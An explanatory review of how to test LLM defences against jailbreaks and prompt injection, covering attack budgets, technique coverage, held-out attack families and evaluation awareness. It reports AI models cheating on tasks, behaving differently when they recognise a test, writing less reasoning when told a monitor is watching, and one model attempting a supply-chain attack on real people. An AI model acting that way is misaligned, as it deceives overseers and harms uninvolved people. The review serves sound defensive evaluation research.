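An attack can pass the control and still be inadequate, as happened in two flawed evaluations. In one, the developers had aimed a sound attack at the wrong target, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The control could not reveal this because the altered network made no mistakes for the attack to correct. In the other, the planted errors were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Testers should therefore also try a random attack on the control, and make the control harder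 if that attack does well.

The fixed attacks never broke the positive control, an undefended GPT-5 Mini, so their failure against a defended version was not evidence that the defence worked.

A control can also make the attackers look better than they are. The publisher's planted weakness might be easier to find than a natural one, or the real system might detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully, while the control does not. In either case, q₁ would be too high for the real system, and a failed attack would be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

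Estimating q₀ is even harder, because testers need a model that they know to be acceptable. If their only reason for believing a model is acceptable is that earlier attacks failed, the argument is circular. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence. If q₁ is 0.9 and the testers can say only that q₀ is at most 0.5, a failed campaign provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence.

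### If every defence fails, can testers rank them?

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that a success rate does not measure how much effort an attack took. Security engineers rate a system by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it, because real attackers have limited resources. If one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, the attack success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both. On this view, a defender should try to make attacks require more effort than realistic attackers can manage, rather than try to achieve perfect robustness. If testers set no limit on the attacker's effort, every defence may fail, and the results won't show which one is best.

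Athalye and colleagues had already rejected artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. If breaking one defence takes a second and breaking another takes ten, they don't consider the second more robust. Nasr and colleagues likewise say they wanted to know whether a defence was effective, not how hard it was to break. Developers who report an attack success rate near zero invite readers to conclude that attacks will fail. An affordable attack that usually works refutes that conclusion, and testers can estimate the attack's price separately, as FAR.AI did.

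The search attack in that study could make at most 800 queries per scenario. Successful attacks took a median of fewer than 100 queries for all but one combination of model and defence.

The objection is stronger when testers want to compare defences. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates may not be comparable, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. Testing some defences harder than others can also distort a comparison. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, used adaptive attacks only on its own defence, and acknowledges that the rival defences may therefore be more vulnerable than they appear.

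Testers can measure how much an attacker has to change an image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks defences by the smallest successful changes, so the ranking does not depend on any one limit on the size of the change. Text has no natural equivalent, as *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out, so testers have to compare attacks by queries, time or computation. They can also report success rates at several budgets. For an adaptive prompt-injection attack on Claude Opus 4.5, Narisetty and colleagues quote success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

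Even with equal budgets, which model looks more robust can depend on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training, allowing ten steps per goal. The extra training reduced the success rate of a request-rewriting attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of a gradient attack from 36% to 67%. If the attacker uses whichever of the study's three attacks works best on each model, the safety-trained model is more robust, with a success rate of 83% against it and 98% against the original.

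Testers can therefore limit an attacker's resources and still let the attacker adapt. Budget-limited robustness covers every attacker who stays within the budget B, including one who has studied the defence. A developer who claims only that a defence makes attacks resource-intensive still has to test that claim against someone who knows how the defence works.

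## How much of the attack space a test covers

An attacker who adapts may still use only one kind of attack. The fan who beat the publisher's filter switched from posing as a proofreader to posing as a typesetter, but both attacks were false claims about a job. Testing the chatbot with such claims for a week would not show whether it would reveal the murderer in a conversation in Welsh. Tests support a claim of robustness only if the probes cover the kinds of attack the system will face.

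Coverage is the share of a set that a test has exercised. The set might contain inputs, attack techniques, harms or parts of the network, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester specifies the set.

A test can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate in *SoK* that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Testers therefore group inputs by technique (how an attacker constructs the attack) and count the techniques. Coverage of techniques can be much higher than coverage of inputs. For example, FAR.AI's 1,000 random jailbreaks used all 23 of its core strategies but less than 0.001% of the possible combinations.

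Coverage of harms concerns the damage an attack does. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, searched an open model for six kinds of misbehaviour, including leaking data and misusing tools, and reported "full category coverage" because at least one attack had succeeded in each. They chose the six categories themselves and did not include help with making weapons. Their rule also counts a category as covered only if an attack succeeds in it, so a category in which the model resisted thousands of attempts would count as uncovered despite the thorough testing.

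A test can have high coverage of one kind and low coverage of another. If the publisher's staff try the proofreader claim on every novel in the catalogue, they cover all the endings the chatbot might reveal, but only one technique.

### Counting neurons

Coverage of a network's parts is an idea from software testing. Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, because a line that never runs could contain any mistake. This doesn't work for a neural network, since almost any input runs all of its code and what it has learned is in its weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed counting neurons, the small units that each compute one number from the numbers they receive:

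neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons).

The standard test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits. This seemed to leave much room for better tests, but coverage depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a six-neuron network whose coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

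Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether higher neuron coverage helps find errors. They took two standard attacks on image networks, added a term that rewards the attack for activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. The researchers warn against generating tests to increase neuron coverage, though they don't conclude that the measure is useless.

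*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why the measure fails. Such criteria divide the network's possible internal states into small regions. Adversarial examples are found throughout those regions, so covering more regions doesn't help a tester find failures. Earlier high-coverage tests probably found errors because they were searching for them, rather than because of their coverage.

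Researchers later invented more elaborate measures. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that any coverage measure should have a known maximum, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should never fall when someone adds a test. They show that a prominent measure from 2023, based on how widely neurons' outputs vary, can break the last rule. Two tests that push a neuron to +10 and −10 score 100, and adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5. The share of techniques tried from a fixed list of attacks meets all three requirements. If people add new attacks to the list, though, an old test's coverage falls even though the test hasn't changed.

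### Why a gap flatters the system

Let R(c) be the share of goals on which a system withstands the best attacker who may use only technique c. Let C be the set of all techniques and S the ones that the testers tried. Then

min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C.

C contains every technique in S plus the untested ones, so the minimum over C can be lower than the minimum over S but never higher. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) concludes that a test overstates robustness unless it includes the technique the system resists least.

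Suppose the chatbot protects 90% of its novels when users lie about their jobs, 95% when they disguise requests as fiction, and 40% when they ask in Welsh. Testers who leave out Welsh will report a minimum of 90% instead of 40%.

Even the lowest score across all techniques can overstate robustness, because an attacker may use more than one. If asking in Welsh reveals the endings of 60 novels out of 100 and false job claims reveal 10 others, a fan who tries both will get 70 endings. The chatbot protects only 30% of its novels against that fan, although it protects at least 40% against each technique alone.

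The inequality also assumes the best possible attacker for each technique, and real testers may be much weaker. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, so its search had not made full use of it.

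Chance can instead make a measured minimum too low. Suppose a system resists each of 34 techniques 90% of the time, and testers try each one on 20 goals. If the results are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one technique will succeed on five or more of its 20 goals, which would put the system's measured resistance to it at 75% or lower. Testers should therefore retest the apparent weak point on new goals before reporting it.

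An attack success rate also hides gaps, because it is usually an average over the techniques in the test. A developer could halve the rate by adding an equal number of probes that never work, without making the system any safer.

### Who draws up the list

Damianakis and Psounis drew up PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections. Its six classes are the things they found an attacker can change in an injected text while still requesting the same thing: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason given for complying, the situation the model is told to imagine, and the form the reply must take. They divide these classes into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

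Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic, not a proven list. As evidence that six are enough, they went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. But they did the sorting themselves, and they set aside 709 of the categories as describing something other than how an attacker constructs the text.

PIAtlas deliberately leaves out the attacker's goal, how the attack was found, and how it is delivered, including where the attacker hides the text and how many messages the attack takes. It also excludes altered images and sounds that contain no readable instruction. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that many of the attacks worked because of how they were delivered. A test could therefore cover all 34 techniques and still miss the delivery method that makes a real attack work.

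The taxonomy is still useful for showing what existing tests lack. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to sort 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. On a sample of 300, the model's labels agreed closely with those of one of the researchers.

| What the attack changes | Share of benchmark templates | Share of contest templates |
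|---|---|---|
| Apparent source | 35% | 76% |
| Legibility to filters | 5% | 69% |
| Reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Imagined situation | 14% | 4% |
| Form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

Nearly every template in both groups also manipulated the instruction itself. Four benchmarks that developers often use to test defences for agents each contained only two to four of the six classes. A defence that does well on one of these benchmarks may never have faced an attack disguised to get past a filter, which most of the contest's attackers tried.

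The contest figures describe attempted attacks, and only about 2% of submissions succeeded, so they don't show which attacks work. They also come from a single contest about email, and attackers facing other defences might try different attacks.

### More successes or more techniques

AutoPI is an automated attacker that uses PIAtlas to guide its search and measure coverage. Damianakis and Psounis ran it against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel. Each of the 949 scenarios pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal.

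One study compared two ways of using up to 529 attempts on each scenario. In the first, a sweep, a language model wrote one injection for every sub-technique and then up to three variants of each injection that failed. In the second, the model kept reworking the attack that comes with the benchmark.

| Search | Scenarios broken | Techniques with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep of the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
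| Reworking one attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |

Reworking the benchmark's attack produced more successes than the sweep because that attack was already strong, but nearly all of these successes kept some feature of the original. Reworking found 20 techniques, all within the first 100 attempts. The sweep found 24 techniques in its first 100 attempts and seven more after that.

Three rival attackers each succeeded with at most 22 techniques. One of them, trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successes involved a claim of authority. Attackers trained only to succeed often lose variety.

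The comparison favours AutoPI somewhat, because the list that guides its attacks is also used to score them. Damianakis and Psounis tried to correct for this by having another model label every attacker's successes from the text alone. An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so they compared the attackers at 98 successes each. The sweep still led, but only by 22.9 techniques to 20.4. Labelling from the text can overcount techniques, since an injection that combines five gets credit for all five even if only one of them worked.

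These figures count only the techniques that succeeded, not all the techniques the test tried. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, the sweep was just as broad but broke only six of 97 scenarios and succeeded with nine techniques. The low count therefore reflects the model's resistance. To argue that a system is robust, a developer needs to know how many techniques the testers tried and how hard they tried each one.

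Trying a technique once or twice may not be enough to test it. Three techniques never worked in the sweep but did work for a rival. Requesting a technique also does not guarantee that the attack will use it. Only 73% of the sweep's labelled successes showed the sub-technique that AutoPI had requested.

The sweep also targeted only one sub-technique at a time, whereas the typical benchmark template combines three techniques. AutoPI's version of the list has 132 sub-techniques, which make 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three, so a test can cover every item on the list and still leave almost all the combinations untried.

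*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a different definition of coverage. Its system attacks AI agents and counts a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, an injection method, and a place where the attacker puts the text. The system's two search strategies are exploiting, which returns to promising attacks, and exploring, which looks for untested ones.

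| Search | Tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both together | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting had a higher success rate than exploring but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The counts depend on what He and colleagues treat as distinct vulnerabilities. If the same trick works from an email and from a calendar entry, they count two vulnerabilities, while PIAtlas would count one technique.

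The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. Among three defences that He and colleagues tested, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PIGuard.

### Variety that is only on the surface

A count of techniques doesn't show how evenly an attacker uses them. Coverage is four out of four whether 100 successes are split equally among four techniques or 97 come from one technique and one comes from each of the other three.

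He and colleagues therefore report two measures of evenness. If a share pₖ of the successes falls in category k, and there are K categories, these are

normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ².

The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two randomly chosen successes fall in different categories. For the even split, the entropy is 1 and the index is 0.75. For the lopsided split, they are about 0.12 and 0.06. Entropy gives more weight to rare categories, while the index mostly reflects the common ones. Neither measure can reveal a category missing from the list.

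An attacker may also vary its methods while causing the same few kinds of damage. When He and colleagues ran their system with a smaller attacking model, the entropy across methods stayed at about 0.77, but the entropy across consequences was 0.59, compared with 0.90 for a stronger model.

Other researchers avoid lists and measure how much the attacks' texts differ. They compare the words or the embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. An attacker can raise these diversity scores without finding anything new. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which trained attackers did so by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant opening words.

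The result also depends on which program produces the embeddings. Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successes from the AutoPI sweep and a rival called PIMiner. With one program's embeddings, the two sets were about equally varied, but with another's, PIMiner's set was more varied. A count of techniques is harder to inflate with trivial edits, but an attacker could still raise it by using more techniques in each text.

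### Estimating what nobody has found

Suppose testers have collected 1,000 successful attacks, and 20 of them use a technique that appears only once in the collection. The Good–Turing rule estimates that the next success has about a 2% chance of using a technique the testers have not yet seen. In general, if n₁ techniques appear exactly once among n successes, the chance is about

n₁ / n.

I. J. Good published the underlying result in 1953, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) credits it to him and Alan Turing.

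It works because, if 1,001 successes are put in random order, each is equally likely to come last. The last one uses a new technique only if no other success uses it, so the chance of this equals the share of successes whose technique appears only once. The testers have only 1,000 successes, but one more would hardly change that share.

The mathematics is exact on average. If each success uses technique k with probability pₖ, the expected chance of a new technique after n successes is

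Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ.

*Forking* (2026) gives the identity behind the rule: this sum equals the expected number of techniques seen exactly once in n + 1 successes, divided by n + 1.

An estimate from a single collection can still mislead. According to a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the true chance of something new after n draws exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−ε²n). For 1,000 successes, this guarantees only that the chance has less than a 5% probability of being 5.5 percentage points or more above its expected value, which is a wide margin when the estimate is 2%.

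The estimate also does not show how many techniques remain. The 2% might come from one technique or from thousands of rarer ones. An attacker who already knows one of them can use it every time, so that attacker's chance of success can exceed 2%. If no attack has succeeded, the testers have no successes to count and cannot make the estimate.

The rule assumes that every success is an independent draw from the same source, so it applies only to testers who keep testing exactly as before. A different tester may favour techniques that the first one never uses. After its hundredth attempt, AutoPI's reworking search found no new technique in more than 400 further attempts per scenario. Anyone judging by that record alone would have expected little more to find, but the sweep succeeded with 11 more techniques than the search did.

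An adaptive search breaks the assumption even when the tester stays the same, because the probabilities change as the tester learns. Software engineers met this problem in fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically generated inputs to expose its faults. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme studied fuzzing with methods for estimating unseen species. In 2021 he and two colleagues showed that the usual estimates are too low when a fuzzer builds new inputs from its earlier discoveries, because the chance of reaching a particular fault rises during the search. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks small enough may therefore stop far too early.

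Testers can partly avoid this by treating each complete campaign as one draw. Suppose they run ten independent campaigns with the same procedure, and four techniques each appear in only one campaign. By the same reasoning, the next campaign should yield about 0.4 new techniques on average (4/10).

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined version of the rule to estimate how many theorems a language model could state beyond those it has already stated. Repeatedly asking an unchanged model the same question fits the assumption of independent draws much better than an attacker's attempts do, because the attacker learns from each reply.

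### Test prompts and real traffic

Kaur measured how closely test prompts resemble the messages people ordinarily send, comparing two lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Based on their words, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Based on embeddings, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. Any list on a narrow theme would probably show such a gap, because ordinary queries cover so many subjects.

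The gap matters if a developer uses these lists to make a claim about ordinary use. Suppose the chatbot reveals the murderer whenever a question contains a spelling mistake, but the publisher's editors have corrected every question in the test. The chatbot could get a perfect score and still spoil endings for a large share of its visitors. Kaur argues more generally that a test with no failures sets no upper limit on failures in real traffic unless some assumption links the two.

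The measured gap does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly reflects ordinary use, and a list of attacks should differ from ordinary use even if it closely matches what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking that match would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Contest entries such as those from LLMail-Inject are only a partial substitute, because the organisers choose the target and the goals, and the participants lose nothing if someone notices them.

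## Whether resistance carries over to attacks and conditions outside the test

Real attackers will try methods that the testers did not, and some will attack a later version of the product. A developer who relies on a good test result therefore assumes that the model's resistance generalises, or carries over to attacks and conditions outside the test.

Suppose the publisher replaces its word filter with training. It gives the chatbot many examples of people who claim to be proofreaders, each followed by a refusal. The habit of refusing might carry over a short distance or a long one:

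| Distance from the training | Example | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording of a known attack | A reader is "checking the proofs" instead of being "the proofreader" | Some wordings of each attack |
| New attack of a known kind | A reader claims to be the typesetter | Some attacks in each family |
| New kind of attack | A reader asks in Welsh | Whole families of attack |
| New tasks and tools | The chatbot starts answering readers' email | Whole applications |

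A held-out attack is one that developers keep out of training and tuning to test generalisation. The held-out attacks have to match the claim the developers want to make. If the publisher has 2,000 proofreader questions, trains the chatbot on 1,600 picked at random and tests it on the other 400, a perfect score shows only that the chatbot can handle rewordings of the training questions.

Even a change in presentation can defeat a defence. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which presenting the same data leak differently raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ASPIRE, tested several defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The PIGuard filter cut the success rate of fixed prompt injections from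 33.3% to 3.33%. It gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks, which kept the attacker's goal but revised the text, and which succeeded 33.8% of the time with the filter and 32.1% without it.

### Testing on whole families

He and colleagues also built their own defence, RETA, and tested it on tasks and attacks not used in training. They trained on simulated shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, and tested on banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack. Training began with six simple families of attack, and they tested on five others.

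The held-out attack families are the better test of a defence because they succeeded against the undefended model 25% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% to 17% for the six starting families.

The test had 2,100 cases, 420 for each of five attack families, but it provides only five observations for a claim about new kinds of attack. Even if all five families had failed completely and were a random sample of the kinds that attackers use, the 95% upper bound on the share of kinds that work would be 45%. The sample is not random, because researchers choose families that someone has already published.

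### How a held-out set leaks

A held-out set leaks when it contains items close to those in training. The measured success rate is then a mixture. If a share s of the held-out attacks resembles the training attacks and succeeds at rate a, and the rest succeeds at rate b, testers will measure

sa + (1 − s)b.

Before building RETA, He and colleagues tried a simpler defence that seems to have had this problem. To a set of fixed training attacks, they added new ones written by RL-Hammer, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt injections. They turned the successful attacks into examples of safe behaviour and trained Qwen3-4B on them. The average attack success rate over the five held-out families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of them, InjecAgent, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

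The new training attacks clustered around two templates, and the paper lists both among its held-out families. The average therefore probably includes attacks that the model had in effect trained on. If those two families succeeded 3% of the time after training and the other three 30.7%, the average would be 19.6%. This is only an illustration, since other combinations would give the same average, but it shows how leakage in two of the five families could improve the average even if the model made no progress on the other three.

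Leaving a family of attacks out of the starting examples does not prevent this kind of leak, because an automated attacker can rediscover that family. Developers can also leak a held-out set by repeatedly adjusting a defence until it scores well on that set.

The rise on InjecAgent is weak evidence that the training did harm. It amounts to 21 more successes in 420 cases, and if the two sets of results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The experiment better supports the conclusion that the training failed to help against this family. The training did help against an adaptive search, whose success rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

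### Whether variety in training helps

If training on a narrow set of attacks teaches narrow resistance, more varied attacks should broaden it. Damianakis and Psounis report that *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) found that resistance to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training attacks covered more skills, even though the amount of training data stayed the same. Had the amount grown too, the extra examples might have explained the improvement. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a finding from HarmBench that training on attacks protects least against attacks unlike those in the training.

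He and colleagues measured the variety of attacks with a dictionary of strategies. A language model describes the strategy behind each new attack, a program finds the few dictionary entries that best account for it, and a judge rates how fully those entries explain the attack, from 1 to 5. The attacker earns a larger reward for attacks that the dictionary explains badly. To look for leaks, testers could use a similar score to check how well the training strategies explain each held-out attack.

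To test whether rewarding an attacker for variety helped, researchers ran one attacker with the reward and one without. After every 50 steps, they trained a fresh defender on the latest attacks and tested it on ChatInject, a held-out family of attacks. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% to 25% over the run. With it, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. The trends favour variety, but the first defender in the run without the reward did as well as the last defender in the run with it, so this comparison doesn't show that variety produced a better defender.

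The difference was larger in another of their comparisons, where an adaptive search succeeded in 50.0% of 40 cases against a defender trained only on fixed attacks and in 17.5% against one trained on the varied attacks. But the varied attacks had also all succeeded against the undefended model, so variety may not be the only reason they were better training material.

SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer replies that ignore injected instructions, is the main evidence that narrow training can carry over to other attacks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, its developers trained a model on two simple types of attack and reported that it resisted stronger types not used in training.

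Results for its successor, Meta-SecAlign, depend on the attacker. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, held-out fixed attacks succeeded 3.52% of the time and six adaptive attacks averaged 12.5%, well below the 32.1% without a defence. Yet Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign at least 95% of the time. Their figure is for their best attack, whereas He and colleagues averaged six, and the models and budgets also differed. Meta-SecAlign's resistance therefore carried over to attacks outside its training, but not to every adaptive attacker.

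### Has the model learned the harm or the wording?

A hopeful explanation for good results on held-out attacks is that the model has learned what is harmful, not just what attacks look like. If so, it should also resist attacks that nobody has invented yet. For prompt injection, He and colleagues make a version of this argument. An attacker can rewrite the injected text in endless ways but can't change what the user asked for, so checking each action against the user's request gives a model a more stable basis for defence than inspecting the text.

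High resistance to familiar attacks fits both explanations. To separate them, testers can change the wording while keeping the harm the same, and change the harm while keeping the wording the same:

| Request | In the wording of a known attack | In new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the murderer? | Both kinds of model refuse | Only a model that learned the harm refuses |
| How many pages are there? | Only a model that learned the wording refuses | Both kinds of model answer |

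If the chatbot keeps the secret from a typesetter but tells a proofreader the page count, that would be evidence that it had learned what makes a request harmful. If it reveals the secret to the typesetter or refuses to give the proofreader the page count, it is probably reacting to the wording. Testers need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the tests in the top row.

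He and colleagues ran something close to this test. They trained one model on attacks, and another on attacks plus written reasoning about whether each action followed from the user's request. Adding the reasoning lowered the success rate of held-out attacks from 19.6% to 4.19%, and that of an adaptive search from 40.0% to 27.5%. It also raised the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present from 49.5% to 54.6%, though the original model had completed 61.9%. Both improvements are what one would expect from a model that relies less on wording. But the adaptive search, which rewrites the attack, still succeeded in 11 of 40 cases.

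The finished version of RETA did better. Six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.92% against it, compared with 32.1% against the undefended model, and the most successful reached 7.5%. These tests used only 40 cases, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run.

In some of the remaining failures, which fit neither explanation, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out. Damianakis and Psounis cite research which found that language models encode refusal separately from their judgement of harm, which may explain these failures. A model can therefore learn what is harmful, recognise it in a new attack and still comply, so testers have to score what the model does as well as what it writes about the request. RETA also made the opposite mistake and rejected outside information that the user's task required.

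### New tasks, new tools and new places for an attack

He and colleagues also tested RETA, without further training, on two benchmarks with different tasks, tools and scoring methods. On ASB, attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time with no defence, 16.2% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.10% with RETA. On InjecAgent, the rates were 55.4%, 4.20% and 0.100%. Both defences carried over well, but all of these attacks were fixed, so the results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts to the new tools.

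Resistance can also fail to carry over when an attack moves to a different part of the model's input. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, and that this made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection evaluation in the document, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A model can do well on a set of evaluations and still have a weakness that they miss and that its training helped to create.

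### When a model recognises a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and not in real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts resembling real use.

UK AISI published new measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

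A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The audit and the UK AISI test used different scenarios and definitions, so subtracting one figure from the other would not be valid. Cheema also points out that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

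Counting a model's remarks about being tested can underestimate how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models' internal activity differed between tests and real use even when their answers hardly did. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which would leave fewer remarks to count.

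The count can also rise for unimportant reasons. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, but according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

### What recognition implies about conduct

A model that recognises a test might behave better, behave worse or carry on as before. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Recognising the test makes this possible, but doesn't show that the model is doing it.

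A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives the clearest sign of better behaviour. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one line in one artificial task.

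*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found the opposite effect. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that separates tests from real use, then sent it 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Attack success rates moved by 7.5 percentage points, falling when they pushed the model towards real use and rising when they pushed it towards a test. Random alterations had no such effect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 also appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

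Models can also mistake real life for a test. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply chain attack on real, uninvolved people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

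Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

### Which tests recognition weakens most

Recognition does most damage to a clean result. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is under test, all the tests together can reveal no more than that policy does. A simple case shows why. Suppose an unsafe model decides once, at the start, whether it is being tested. With probability w it decides that it is, and then behaves exactly like an acceptable model throughout. If Λ₀ is the likelihood ratio that a clean result would have had without recognition, the ratio is now

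Λ = w + (1 − w)Λ₀.

Λ cannot fall below w, however many probes the testers send. If w is 10%, someone who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe can never lower that probability below 9%. The regulator who needed Λ to reach 1/100 could not approve any model with w above 1%. If the model instead judged separately whether each probe was a test, recognition would only make failures rarer, and testers could compensate by sending more probes.

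The 96% from UK AISI is not an estimate of w, because a model can consider whether it is being tested, remain unsure, and behave as it would have anyway. Testers would need to know how often recognising a test makes an unsafe model behave acceptably, and none of these measurements shows that.

Tests of what a model chooses to do are the most vulnerable to the model recognising that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also checked whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. A model could hide a tendency to sabotage just by doing its job properly during the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading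 model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Jailbreak tests are less affected by a model's suspicion that it is being tested, for two reasons. A filter separate from the model does not change its decisions because the model suspects a test, so results that depend mostly on filters, such as FAR.AI's for Fable 5, should be affected less. And if a jailbreak produces usable instructions for a weapon, they are just as dangerous whether or not the model suspected a test. Refusals by the model itself are less reliable evidence of how it behaves outside the test, because it might refuse more readily when it suspects one.

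Testers can measure the effect by giving a model the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. But the comparison works only if the model takes the unmarked version for real use. If it suspects a test in nearly every run, adding a line that confirms this will change little, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same in tests and in real use.

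## Testing, repairing and testing again

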